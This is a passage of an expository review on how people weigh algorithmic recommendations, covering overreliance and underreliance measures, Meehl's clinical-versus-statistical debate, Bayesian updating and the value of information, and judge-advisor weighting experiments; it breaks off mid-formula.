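# When people follow algorithmic recommendations: theories of human decision-making and the problem of explanation

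## What does it mean to take an algorithm's recommendation into a decision?

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a computer program makes a recommendation about a case and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, judges and recruiters make some of their decisions this way, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job. The research comes from psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, and it is older than modern AI. In 1928 there was already a formula for predicting which prisoners would break parole. Most of the research is about when a recommendation changes, or should change, the person's decision.

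Suppose a radiologist studies a chest X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%. A program that has analysed the same image then gives 70%. She looks again and has to decide what to write in the patient's record. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) includes a similar experiment, in which 35 radiologists gave probabilities for findings on X-rays, then reviewed the same 50 cases again with AI assistance. Even in this experiment, it is hard to tell what effect the recommendation had, because a radiologist who changes her estimate on the second reading may have followed the program or may have seen more by looking twice.

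### Forms and timing

The radiologist's program gives a score, and she decides how high it must be before she acts. Other programs suggest an action or a finding, which means somebody, usually the developer, has already chosen the cut-off. A ranked list determines which cases or options a person looks at first, and perhaps which ones she never reaches. Real systems mix these forms. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that had installed a program for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the program detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the radiologist's queue with a bright orange alert and a heat map over the suspicious region. A scan without a detected clot keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

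A language model's written answer is a looser kind of recommendation because it usually contains a conclusion and reasons, and a person can accept one without the other. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. It also notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, in which case nobody can classify the advice as right or wrong.

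The timing of a recommendation matters as much as its form. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) distinguishes four arrangements: the recommendation can appear with the case, only after the person has recorded a judgement, when the person asks for it, or after a delay. Researchers like to record the person's own judgement first, because it shows what she would have decided alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this order. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that radiologists agreed with 84% of the embolism program's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. But the program's alert arrives before or during the reading, so nobody knows how many of those radiologists would have reached the same conclusion without it.

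### When the person and the algorithm disagree

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question and then receives a recommendation that differs from her answer. Exactly one of the two is right, and she can either switch to the recommendation or keep her own answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) base their account of reliance on the four possible outcomes.

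| First judgement | Recommendation | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the algorithm |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |

In this vocabulary, reliance means letting the recommendation determine or shift the decision. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure it as the probability that a person chooses the algorithm's answer when it differs from her own. Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

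The table leaves out every case in which the person and the algorithm agree from the start. If the radiologist and the program both conclude "no clot" and she writes "no clot", her decision looks the same whether she relied on the program or ignored it. Not all researchers exclude these cases. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies took the narrow view, while another ten used an older one based only on the recommendation and the final decision. On the older view, a person who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it after receiving the same wrong recommendation has overrelied.

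A rate of overreliance means little until one knows its denominator. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions with AI help were misled in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out right. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the person started out right and the advice was wrong, and their figure is far higher. They asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a program's verdict, and chose the 16 reviews so that the program was wrong on half of them. The 100 participants who saw the verdict without an explanation kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time and gave way in the other 28.1% of cases. When they had started out wrong and the advice was correct, they gave way only 29.6% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice,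 but participants were about equally reluctant to switch whether the program was right or wrong, so they lacked discrimination, the ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

The share of recommendations a person follows is therefore a poor measure of how well she decides. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with arithmetic. Suppose a program is right about two of three scans, and a doctor follows it on two of them. If she overrides its one mistake, she gets all three right, but if she overrides a correct answer and follows the mistake, she gets only one right.

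All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. In medicine, the "right answer" is often another doctor's label, so the error count depends on whose label is used. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured overreliance at 15.6% under the original labels for 50 images and at 7.8% under an independent radiologist's standard, though the second figure covers only the 27 unambiguous images. When the researchers counted the ambiguous images as healthy, they found 354 instances of overreliance; when they counted them as diseased, they found 533 in the same participants' responses.

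### Reliance and trust

Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record, while trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the algorithm when it could fail. The two often go together, but not always. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Conversely, someone who generally trusts an adviser may reject a particular piece of advice as mistaken. A person may also rely on a system she thinks poorly of because her job requires her to use it.

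People's stated trust in an AI system only partly predicts whether they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their trust in an AI system and their intention to rely on it with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behavior. This relationship is too weak for a trust questionnaire to replace a record of decisions.

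### How people should decide, and how they do

The literature on algorithmic recommendations draws on three kinds of decision theory, which answer different questions. A *normative* theory states how people should decide, given certain aims and information. A *descriptive* theory describes how they actually decide. *Prescriptive* work tries to help people decide better given their limitations, for instance by withholding the recommendation until a doctor has committed to a view. Evidence that answers one kind of question does not settle the others. For example, an experiment showing that people ignore good advice may not show how to get them to follow it, and proving that they should follow it does not explain why they ignore it.

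The standard normative theory is expected utility. The decision-maker assigns a probability *p*(*s*) to each possible state of the world *s*, and a utility *u*(*a*, *s*), a number for how good the result would be, to each act *a* in each state. She then picks the act with the highest average, weighted by probability: EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*). Suppose that leaving a real clot untreated is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Treatment is then the better act whenever 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is to say whenever the probability of a clot exceeds 10%. A doctor whose estimate rises from 5% to 20% after she sees the program's output should switch to treatment, although she still thinks that the patient probably has no clot. (How far her estimate ought to rise is a question for the probability calculus.)

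In four out of five such cases, the patient turns out to be healthy. The table of four outcomes then counts the doctor as overrelying, because she dropped a correct judgment to follow a wrong recommendation, even though she made the best available choice every time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore separates reliance graded by its outcome from reliance graded by its strategy, meaning by how well it could be expected to turn out. Guo and colleagues also argue that grading by outcome leads to contradictions. People assisted by an algorithm often do better than people alone but worse than the algorithm alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong recommendations, which looks like following it too much. Guo and colleagues would instead compare how often a person follows the algorithm with how often a rational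 decision-maker would do so on the same information. This is the better standard for a theory of when one *should* follow a recommendation, but the researcher has to know the probabilities to use it. The four outcomes remain useful as a record of what happened.

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, objected in the 1950s that nobody could calculate expected utility for most real choices. People have limited time, memory and attention, and they seldom know all their options, let alone the probabilities. He proposed a theory of bounded rationality, in which people search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop, which he called satisficing. A radiologist with a long queue who accepts an algorithm's negative result without a second look may therefore be acting rationally, depending on how often the shortcut fails in her hospital and what else she does with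 the minutes saved. By the same reasoning, people may disregard a recommendation when the expected gain does not justify the effort of taking it in, as Steyvers and Kumar note.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The modern debate goes back to Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked which of two ways of combining information about a person gives better predictions. In the clinical method an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement, while in the statistical method an equation, a table or a simple count combines them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the early comparisons. In a 1928 parole study of 3,000 offenders in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted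 how many of 21 factors were in each offender's favour, and three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, along with further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student, but they only matched the equation for women and did worse for men.

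Meehl found about 20 such studies, and in every one the formula did as well as the experts or better. By 1996 there were 136. Grove and Meehl counted one side as better only if the gap was large enough to matter, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties, so "formulas beat experts" slightly overstates the result. But in most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more information than the experts. A tie is therefore a weak defence of expert judgement, particularly when the formula is cheaper.

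Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted an equation to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each equation predicted the actual diagnosis better than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the clinician's imperfect weights the same way every time.

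The finding has limits that later retellings tend to omit. It concerns how to combine information, not how to gather it, and some of the formulas used ratings that clinicians had supplied. Meehl also recognised that an expert may know something decisive that the formula leaves out. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Most importantly for later work, these studies compared an expert alone with a formula alone. They did not test what happens when the expert sees the formula's answer and makes the final decision.

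Hospitals and courts have nevertheless often adopted that arrangement, and experts in Meehl's field were slow to accept even that. Grove and Meehl complained that after 66 years of consistent results most professionals still preferred their own judgement. They suggested several reasons, including fear for one's job, injured self-image, attachment to theories and a belief that statistics dehumanise patients, but they mostly blamed poor scientific training. Both were parties to the dispute, and they did not test these explanations. Some experts do now follow algorithms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected 30% of the embolism program's positive findings in its first year and only 12% in its second, which could mean that they had learned how good it was or that they had stopped checking. Five years after its introduction, some radiologists still rejected about half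 of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

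## How would a fully rational person use a recommendation?

The usual standard for judging which of those radiologists were using the embolism program well is the Bayesian benchmark, which is how someone would decide if she combined everything she knows by the rules of probability and then chose the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody decides exactly like this, but the benchmark gives the most that a recommendation could be worth, so it can be used to measure how much of that value people lose.

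### Updating on a flag

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not, so a probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. When an algorithm flags the patient, the doctor multiplies:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

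The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the algorithm flags sick patients than healthy ones. *Bayes at the Bedside* gives it as sensitivity (the share of sick patients who are flagged) divided by one minus specificity (the share of healthy patients who are flagged).

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of disease at 0.30 and treats whenever it is above 0.50. This cut-off, unlike the 10% for a blood clot, means that she considers missing a case as bad as treating a healthy patient. The algorithm flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 8, and it flags this patient. The odds of disease rise from 3:7 to 24:7, a probability of about 0.77, so she should treat. Real programs can be this informative. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, a meta-analysis of programs that detect a parasitic infection, found a pooled likelihood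 ratio of 7.6, enough to raise a probability of 20% to about 66%.

Now suppose that the algorithm drew on blood tests that the doctor had already counted when she arrived at 0.30. The flag partly repeats what she already knows, so she needs the likelihood ratio among patients with the same blood test results as this patient. That ratio may be much lower than 8, because the algorithm flags healthy people with worrying blood tests more often than healthy people in general. If it flags 40% of those healthy people and still flags 80% of the sick, the ratio is only 2. The odds become 6 to 7, a probability of about 0.46, and she should not treat. Multiplying by 8 would count the blood tests twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect, and experiments suggest that it is common.

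When a doctor and an algorithm have separate evidence, their agreement can be much stronger evidence than either opinion alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the algorithm each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. Taken alone, a positive finding from either one means the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both findings are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

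### What a recommendation is worth

The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after seeing it minus the expected utility of deciding without it. In the worked example, a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The table covers 100 patients, each of whom the doctor thinks has a 0.30 chance of disease.

| | Flag is new evidence (ratio 8) | Flag partly repeats her tests (ratio 2) |
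|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 24 | 24 |
| Healthy and flagged | 7 | 28 |
| Sick and not flagged | 6 | 6 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 63 | 42 |
| Right decisions without the algorithm | 70 | 70 |
| Right decisions if she updates correctly | 87 | 70 |
| Right decisions if she treats everyone flagged | 87 | 66 |

Without the algorithm, she treats nobody and is right about the 70 healthy patients. When the flag is new evidence, using it gives her 17 more right decisions per hundred. When it partly repeats her tests, it doesn't improve her decisions, although it still changes her estimate, which rises to 0.46 with a flag and falls to about 0.13 without one. Both figures are below 0.50, so she treats nobody in either case.

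The figures in the second-to-last row cannot fall below those in the row above it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in general in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. For each possible output *k* and act *j*, let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the probability of that output times the expected utility of the act given that output. Someone who decides without looking at the output has to choose one act for all outputs, so the best she can expect is the maximum over *j* of Σ *g*(*k*, *j*), summed over *k*. Someone who looks can choose the best act for each output, so she can expect the sum over *k* of max *g*(*k*, *j*), with the maximum taken over *j*. This is at least as large, because she is free to choose the same act every time, and it is larger unless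 one act is best for every output.

The guarantee holds only on average. Of the 31 patients flagged in the first column, 7 are healthy, and the doctor treats them only because she looked. The proof also depends on conditions set out in Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*. The information must be free, and getting it must not change the facts, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The decision-maker must also be certain that she will update correctly and then choose the best act.

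That last condition matters most for real people. A doctor who knows that she will multiply by 8 when she should multiply by 2 has a good reason not to look at the recommendation, since she would make 66 right decisions instead of 70. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and similar measures, the change in a person's performance equals the value of the algorithm's information given what she already knows, minus a penalty for misusing it. They then model a doctor and an algorithm that each average many small pieces of evidence. Suppose the doctor treats the algorithm's output as independent of her own evidence. If she has less than half of the algorithm's evidence, she still gains from seeing the output. If she has more than half, a weak algorithm makes her decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. A Bayesian doctor would gain whether she had less than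 half of the evidence or more.

The condition that information is free also matters more than it seems to. After a clear flag, a doctor may reasonably order fewer further tests. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses rational people who choose how much more to find out after receiving AI advice. The advice cannot lower the average payoff of their decisions, before subtracting the costs of finding out more, if there are two possible states of the world, such as sick and healthy, but it can if there are three.

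### Following always, never or sometimes

A rational doctor should always follow the algorithm if, once she has seen its output, nothing else she might know about the patient would change the best decision. If no output could change her decision, she can ignore the algorithm. In every other situation, she should follow it in some of the cases where it disagrees with her own judgment and not in others.

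Accuracy alone does not determine which of these situations she is in. Say that an algorithm is right about 90% of patients and a doctor about 75%. If all her evidence is also available to the algorithm, and the algorithm uses it well, she should follow it every time. If she sometimes learns that a patient has taken a drug that distorts the scan, she should generally follow it but override it for those patients. This is private information, like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example. An algorithm that is less accurate than the doctor may likewise be worth consulting, provided that it picks up things that she misses. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a Bayesian always adds something to the algorithm as long as she has some evidence of her own, so replacing her is never the best policy, however accurate the algorithm becomes. (Whether one may reasonably defer to an algorithm that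 one cannot understand is a further dispute among philosophers.)

But private information is valuable only if it can change the decision, and that depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) examines what five radiologists could add to a program that reads chest X-rays. It covers five conditions, which gives 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. On average, the radiologists' readings made the probabilities considerably more accurate. With a treatment threshold of one half, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to be worth more for the decision, in all 25 pairs. With a threshold of five sixths, where treating a healthy patient is five times as bad as missing a sick one, the readings had no estimated value for the decision in 18 of the 25 pairs. Even among the tenth of cases where program and radiologist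 disagreed most, 97.4% of the readings would not have changed the decision. The readings were as informative as before, but almost none could push the probability past the higher threshold. A hospital that sends the most disputed scans for a second reading could therefore be wasting its radiologists' time.

### Comparing people with the benchmark

Guo and colleagues use a version of the benchmark to find out why people do badly with recommendations. Their rational decision-maker sees the case, the person's own first answer and the algorithm's answer, and chooses one of the two answers. The *rational benchmark* is her expected score. The *rational baseline* is the score of someone who must follow either the person or the algorithm in every case and picks whichever is better overall. The gap between the two scores is the most that anyone can gain by choosing case by case.

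People may miss this gain because they follow the algorithm too often or too rarely, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. To separate these two causes, Guo and colleagues calculate the score of a rational decision-maker who must follow the algorithm as often as the real person did but chooses the best cases in which to follow it. The *reliance loss* is the benchmark minus this score, and the *discrimination loss* is this score minus the person's actual score.

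Suppose a doctor and an algorithm disagree in ten cases. The algorithm has an 80% chance of being right in five of them and a 30% chance in the other five, and a careful observer could tell which are which. Always following the algorithm gives 5.5 right answers on average, and never following it gives 4.5. A rational decision-maker follows it only in the first five cases and gets 7.5. The doctor follows it six times, in three cases of each kind, and gets 5.1. Someone who also followed it six times but chose the cases well would get 7.1. The doctor's reliance loss is 0.4 (7.5 − 7.1), and her discrimination loss is 2.0 (7.1 − 5.1). By this definition she overrelies, since the rational number is five. But advising her to rely less would not help, because if she followed the algorithm in five cases chosen just as haphazardly, her average would drop to 5.0.

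Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In the first, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had led them to overrely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than a rational person would have, but this reduced their performance only a little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the second, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. In the third, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw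 the AI's straight away, but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

The exact size of a discrimination loss is somewhat uncertain. When every case is different, as hotel reviews are, the main estimate in effect assumes the rational decision-maker knew how each case turned out, which nobody could have known beforehand. Guo and colleagues' conclusions held when they checked them with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. The framework also covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't apply to a radiologist who starts with an estimate of 20%, sees the program's 70% and settles on 45%.

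### Information that people leave unused

In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues try to identify what a person with a large discrimination loss failed to notice, since the loss alone does not reveal it. They treat people's decisions as evidence and calculate how well a rational decision-maker could do if she knew only those decisions, and how much better she could do if she also knew a particular cue. A large improvement means that people have left the cue unused. If the improvement is small, either they have already used the cue or it is not worth much.

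They applied the method to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Of seven video features, a flickering face was the one that people used worst and the AI used best. Seeing the AI's prediction closed only part of this gap. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They estimated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's unaided decisions contained about 15%, and their decisions with the AI's help contained about 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions alone.

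The 2025 paper also includes an experiment on whether new information matters apart from accuracy. The researchers asked 421 people to estimate house prices from six features, two of which had meaningless labels such as "Feature X". One AI used all six features, with noise added to limit its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Both were off by about 14% on average, but by the researchers' measure the first had 1.8 times as much to add to what people already knew. As the theory predicted, the first AI helped more, but participants got little of the extra benefit. It reduced their average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the second.

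### When the error rates are unknown

To use the flag correctly, the doctor in the worked example needs to know how often the algorithm flags sick patients and how often it flags healthy ones *among patients who look the same to her*. She can't get this from the developer's published sensitivity and specificity, which are averages over the patients in some study. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* points out that likelihood ratios change with the setting, earlier tests, and patients' age and sex.

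Trustworthy probabilities from both the doctor and the algorithm are not enough. A forecaster is calibrated if 80% of the patients she gives an 80% chance of being sick turn out to be sick, and likewise for every other probability. The doctor and the algorithm are both calibrated in the following invented example.

| Doctor's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Patients | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 8 | 8 |
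| 80% | 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 3 | 2 |

Alone, each of them classifies 11 of the 15 patients correctly. Two sensible ways to combine their estimates are to average them or to use whichever is further from 50%. Each rule classifies all four disputed patients as sick and gets only 9 of the 15 right. Someone who knew the whole table would classify the disputed patients as healthy and the last three as sick, and get 14 right.

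Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two sources, unless it essentially always follows the same source. The rule can safely let the other source overrule only when that source is completely certain, and 95% is not enough. A person who has only the two probabilities therefore cannot know whether combining them will help, though the theorem does not show that averaging usually fails.

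A Bayesian who does not know the error rates assigns probabilities to their possible values. Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that the algorithm flags 10% or 40% of healthy patients like this one. The average is 25%, so the likelihood ratio is 80/25, or 3.2, and the flag raises her estimate from 0.30 to about 0.58. She should treat, and this would change only if, before seeing the flag, she were more than about 81% sure that the true figure was 40%. The benchmark still gives an answer, but it now depends on her guess about the algorithm's error rates.

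Good's guarantee also depends on her own probabilities. If the true figure is 40%, she will follow the flag and do worse than if she had never seen it, although looking was rational given what she believed. As Torsell explains, Hosiasson had already made two separate arguments. The first is that a person with more evidence can expect, by her own probabilities, to do at least as well as she would without it. The second is that she will actually do at least as well, which assumes that her probabilities match the real frequencies.

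Some philosophers think that a person who knows this little should not commit to a single probability. If the doctor says only that the probability after the flag is between 0.46 and 0.77, her threshold lies inside the range, and she can no longer decide whether to treat by maximising expected utility. The case for looking at the flag also weakens, because Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Better records would narrow the range. Peng and colleagues argue that any guarantee requires data on the person's predictions, the algorithm's predictions and the outcomes for the same cases. A hospital can collect these data only if its doctors record their predictions before they see the flag.

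## How do people combine a recommendation with their own judgement?

A radiologist who starts with an estimate of 20%, sees the program's estimate of 70% and settles on 45% has moved half of the way to the recommendation. Psychologists have measured this movement since the 1990s, first with advice from other people and later with advice from algorithms. On average, people move less than half of the way. They also tend to move by about the same share whether the advice is good or bad, which can reduce their accuracy more than moving too little on average does.

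### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard experiment goes back to a 1995 paper by the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. A participant, the judge, writes down a numerical estimate, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate, which may come from another participant, an expert or an algorithm. Finally she gives a second estimate, which can be the same as her first. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from her first estimate to the advice that she covers:

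weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 100 kilometres, the adviser says 140 and she settles on 112, the weight on the advice is 12/40, or 0.3. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it.

The weight of advice averages 0.39 across 129 samples with about 17,000 participants. The true figure may be a little lower, since studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the literature. People give more weight, about 0.48, to an adviser they have reason to think is good. But they hardly distinguish between an adviser they know nothing about (0.37) and one they have reason to think is poor (0.32). Most of these advisers were human, and Darrah, Cheung and colleagues found in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* that people discount identical advice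 less when they believe an algorithm produced it.

Psychologists usually compare the average weight with 0.5, which is the best weight if judge and adviser are equally accurate. More generally, if neither tends to err in one direction and their errors are independent, the best weight is *v*(judge) / (*v*(judge) + *v*(adviser)), where *v* is a person's average squared error. A judge with an average squared error of 400, who is typically off by about 20, should give a weight of 0.8 to an adviser with an average of 100. If their accuracies were reversed, the best weight would be 0.2. A low weight is therefore a mistake only if the adviser is accurate enough, compared with the judge, to deserve a higher one.

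How much accuracy a judge loses by discounting advice also depends on the adviser. If judge and adviser both have an average squared error of 400, a weight of 0.3 on the advice reduces the judge's error to 232, and the ideal weight of 0.5 would reduce it to 200, so she gets 84% of the possible benefit. With the better adviser, a weight of 0.3 leaves her error at 205, when she could have reduced it to 80. Discounting therefore loses more accuracy when the adviser is much better than the judge, as an algorithm may be, than when the adviser is a peer.

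### Why people discount advice

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. The judge may remember driving part of the route last summer, but sees only the adviser's figure of 140. If this is right, people with no informed opinion should use advice better. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) found this in three studies in which they kept some participants, whom they called blindfolded, from forming an informed opinion. These participants gave more accurate final estimates than those with a full view of the question. The blindfolded group weighed other people's opinions without bias, while the others stuck to what they already thought. Yet the blindfolded participants were less confident and did not realise they had an advantage.

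Another explanation is that people are overconfident and think their own estimates are more precise than they are. The blindfold studies fit this explanation just as well, because people who haven't formed an estimate can't be overconfident in it.

*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose result is hard to reconcile with either explanation. Participants drew balls from an urn to learn about its contents, and could also learn from a partner's draws. A ball is equally good evidence whoever draws it, yet participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched. They could see all of the partner's evidence, and drawing a ball takes no skill they could be overconfident about. People may give more weight to information because they gathered it themselves. The 41% comes from an experiment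 with 292 adults and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but 4,489 participants with more education showed the same tendency in a simpler experiment.

### What an average weight leaves out

An average weight of 0.3 can mean that everybody moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or that 30% of people copy it and the rest ignore it. The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and researchers usually record a zero when somebody moves away from the advice, which raises the average.

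The measured weight people give to advice also depends on how it is averaged across forecasts. Suppose a forecaster moves 9 units towards advice that was 10 away, and 20 units towards advice that was 100 away. Her weights on the advice are 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55. Fitting a single weight to both forecasts by least squares gives 0.21, because the forecast with the larger gap has much more influence on the fit. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses both kinds of measure in a forecasting experiment. When participants saw recommendations from a company's AI and a personal AI together, about a third of the fitted weight stayed on their own first forecast.

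A more basic problem is that the judge might have changed her estimate without any advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, addressed this by randomly assigning people different recommendations. The participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions depend on how they invest. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could then revise their own, with a bonus for performance. Half saw a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a more cautious one from GPT-4o, but no participant knew which model had produced it. Some people in each half also saw a short paragraph of reasons for the recommendation.

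The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale from 0, the cautious recommendation, to 1, the risky one. The two groups' average final positions differed by about 0.37, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. People who would have changed their minds anyway would have done so in either group, so those changes cancel out when the groups are compared.

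Of all participants, 81% revised their portfolios. Among those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the suggested change. Multiplying these figures gives roughly the 37% above. They also rule out a simple split between people who copy the advice and people who ignore it. Participants who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was clearly better than the recommendation revised as much as the others, but less of their revision was towards it. The paragraph of reasons made no detectable difference.

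Nobody can say whether 37% was too much or too little, because the right portfolio depends on how much risk a person wants. The recommendations changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk. Two models given the same table of products recommended quite different levels of risk. Part of that difference carried over into participants' portfolios, and participants did not know that another model would have recommended a different level.

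### The same weight in every case

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) hypothesised that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information in a given case. They call this *naive advice weighting*. A person who always moves 40% of the way towards the algorithm's prediction, for example, will follow some recommendations too closely and others not closely enough.

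Suppose a shop's planner forecasts weekly sales with the help of an algorithm trained on past sales. The algorithm makes better forecasts from the sales history than she does. In some weeks, however, she knows about a promotion that will sell an extra 50 units, and the algorithm's data doesn't include it. She always averages her own forecast with the algorithm's.

| | Ordinary week | Week with a promotion |
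|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Planner's own forecast | 80 | 130 |
| Average of the two | 90 | 115 |
| Best available forecast | 100 | 150 |

In the ordinary week she has nothing to add and should have accepted 100, so her habit leads to underreliance. The same habit leads to overreliance in the week with the promotion, when she stays too close to the algorithm's recommendation. Telling her to trust the algorithm more would therefore improve her decisions in ordinary weeks but worsen them in promotion weeks.

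In the promotion week, no weight between 0 and 1 gives the right answer of 150, because it lies outside the range between the algorithm's forecast of 100 and her own of 130. Her forecast combines useful private information (the extra 50) with a poor reading of the sales history (80). She should start from the algorithm's 100 and add only the 50 that it leaves out. The weight of advice describes good behaviour poorly here, since the best forecast is further from the algorithm's than her own was.

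Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested the idea in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants showed the bias, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, without revealing how it worked. This helped people judge when to deviate and reduced their error by 25%. In a third, they tried to get participants to stop averaging and use only their private information when they deviated from the algorithm, as the planner should. This reduced error by 34%. People could evidently use their private information well once they knew what the algorithm had left out, though finding this out may be the main difficulty in real workplaces.

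### Radiologists who doubted the AI and amateurs who overrated themselves

A person who adjusts her judgement too little towards a recommendation may be underrating the algorithm or overrating her own information. Two experiments with similar methods reached opposite conclusions about which explanation is correct.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The second mistake is called correlation neglect.

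Researchers estimate such weights with a rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. In its simplest form,

final odds = (AI's odds)^*b* × (own odds)^*c*

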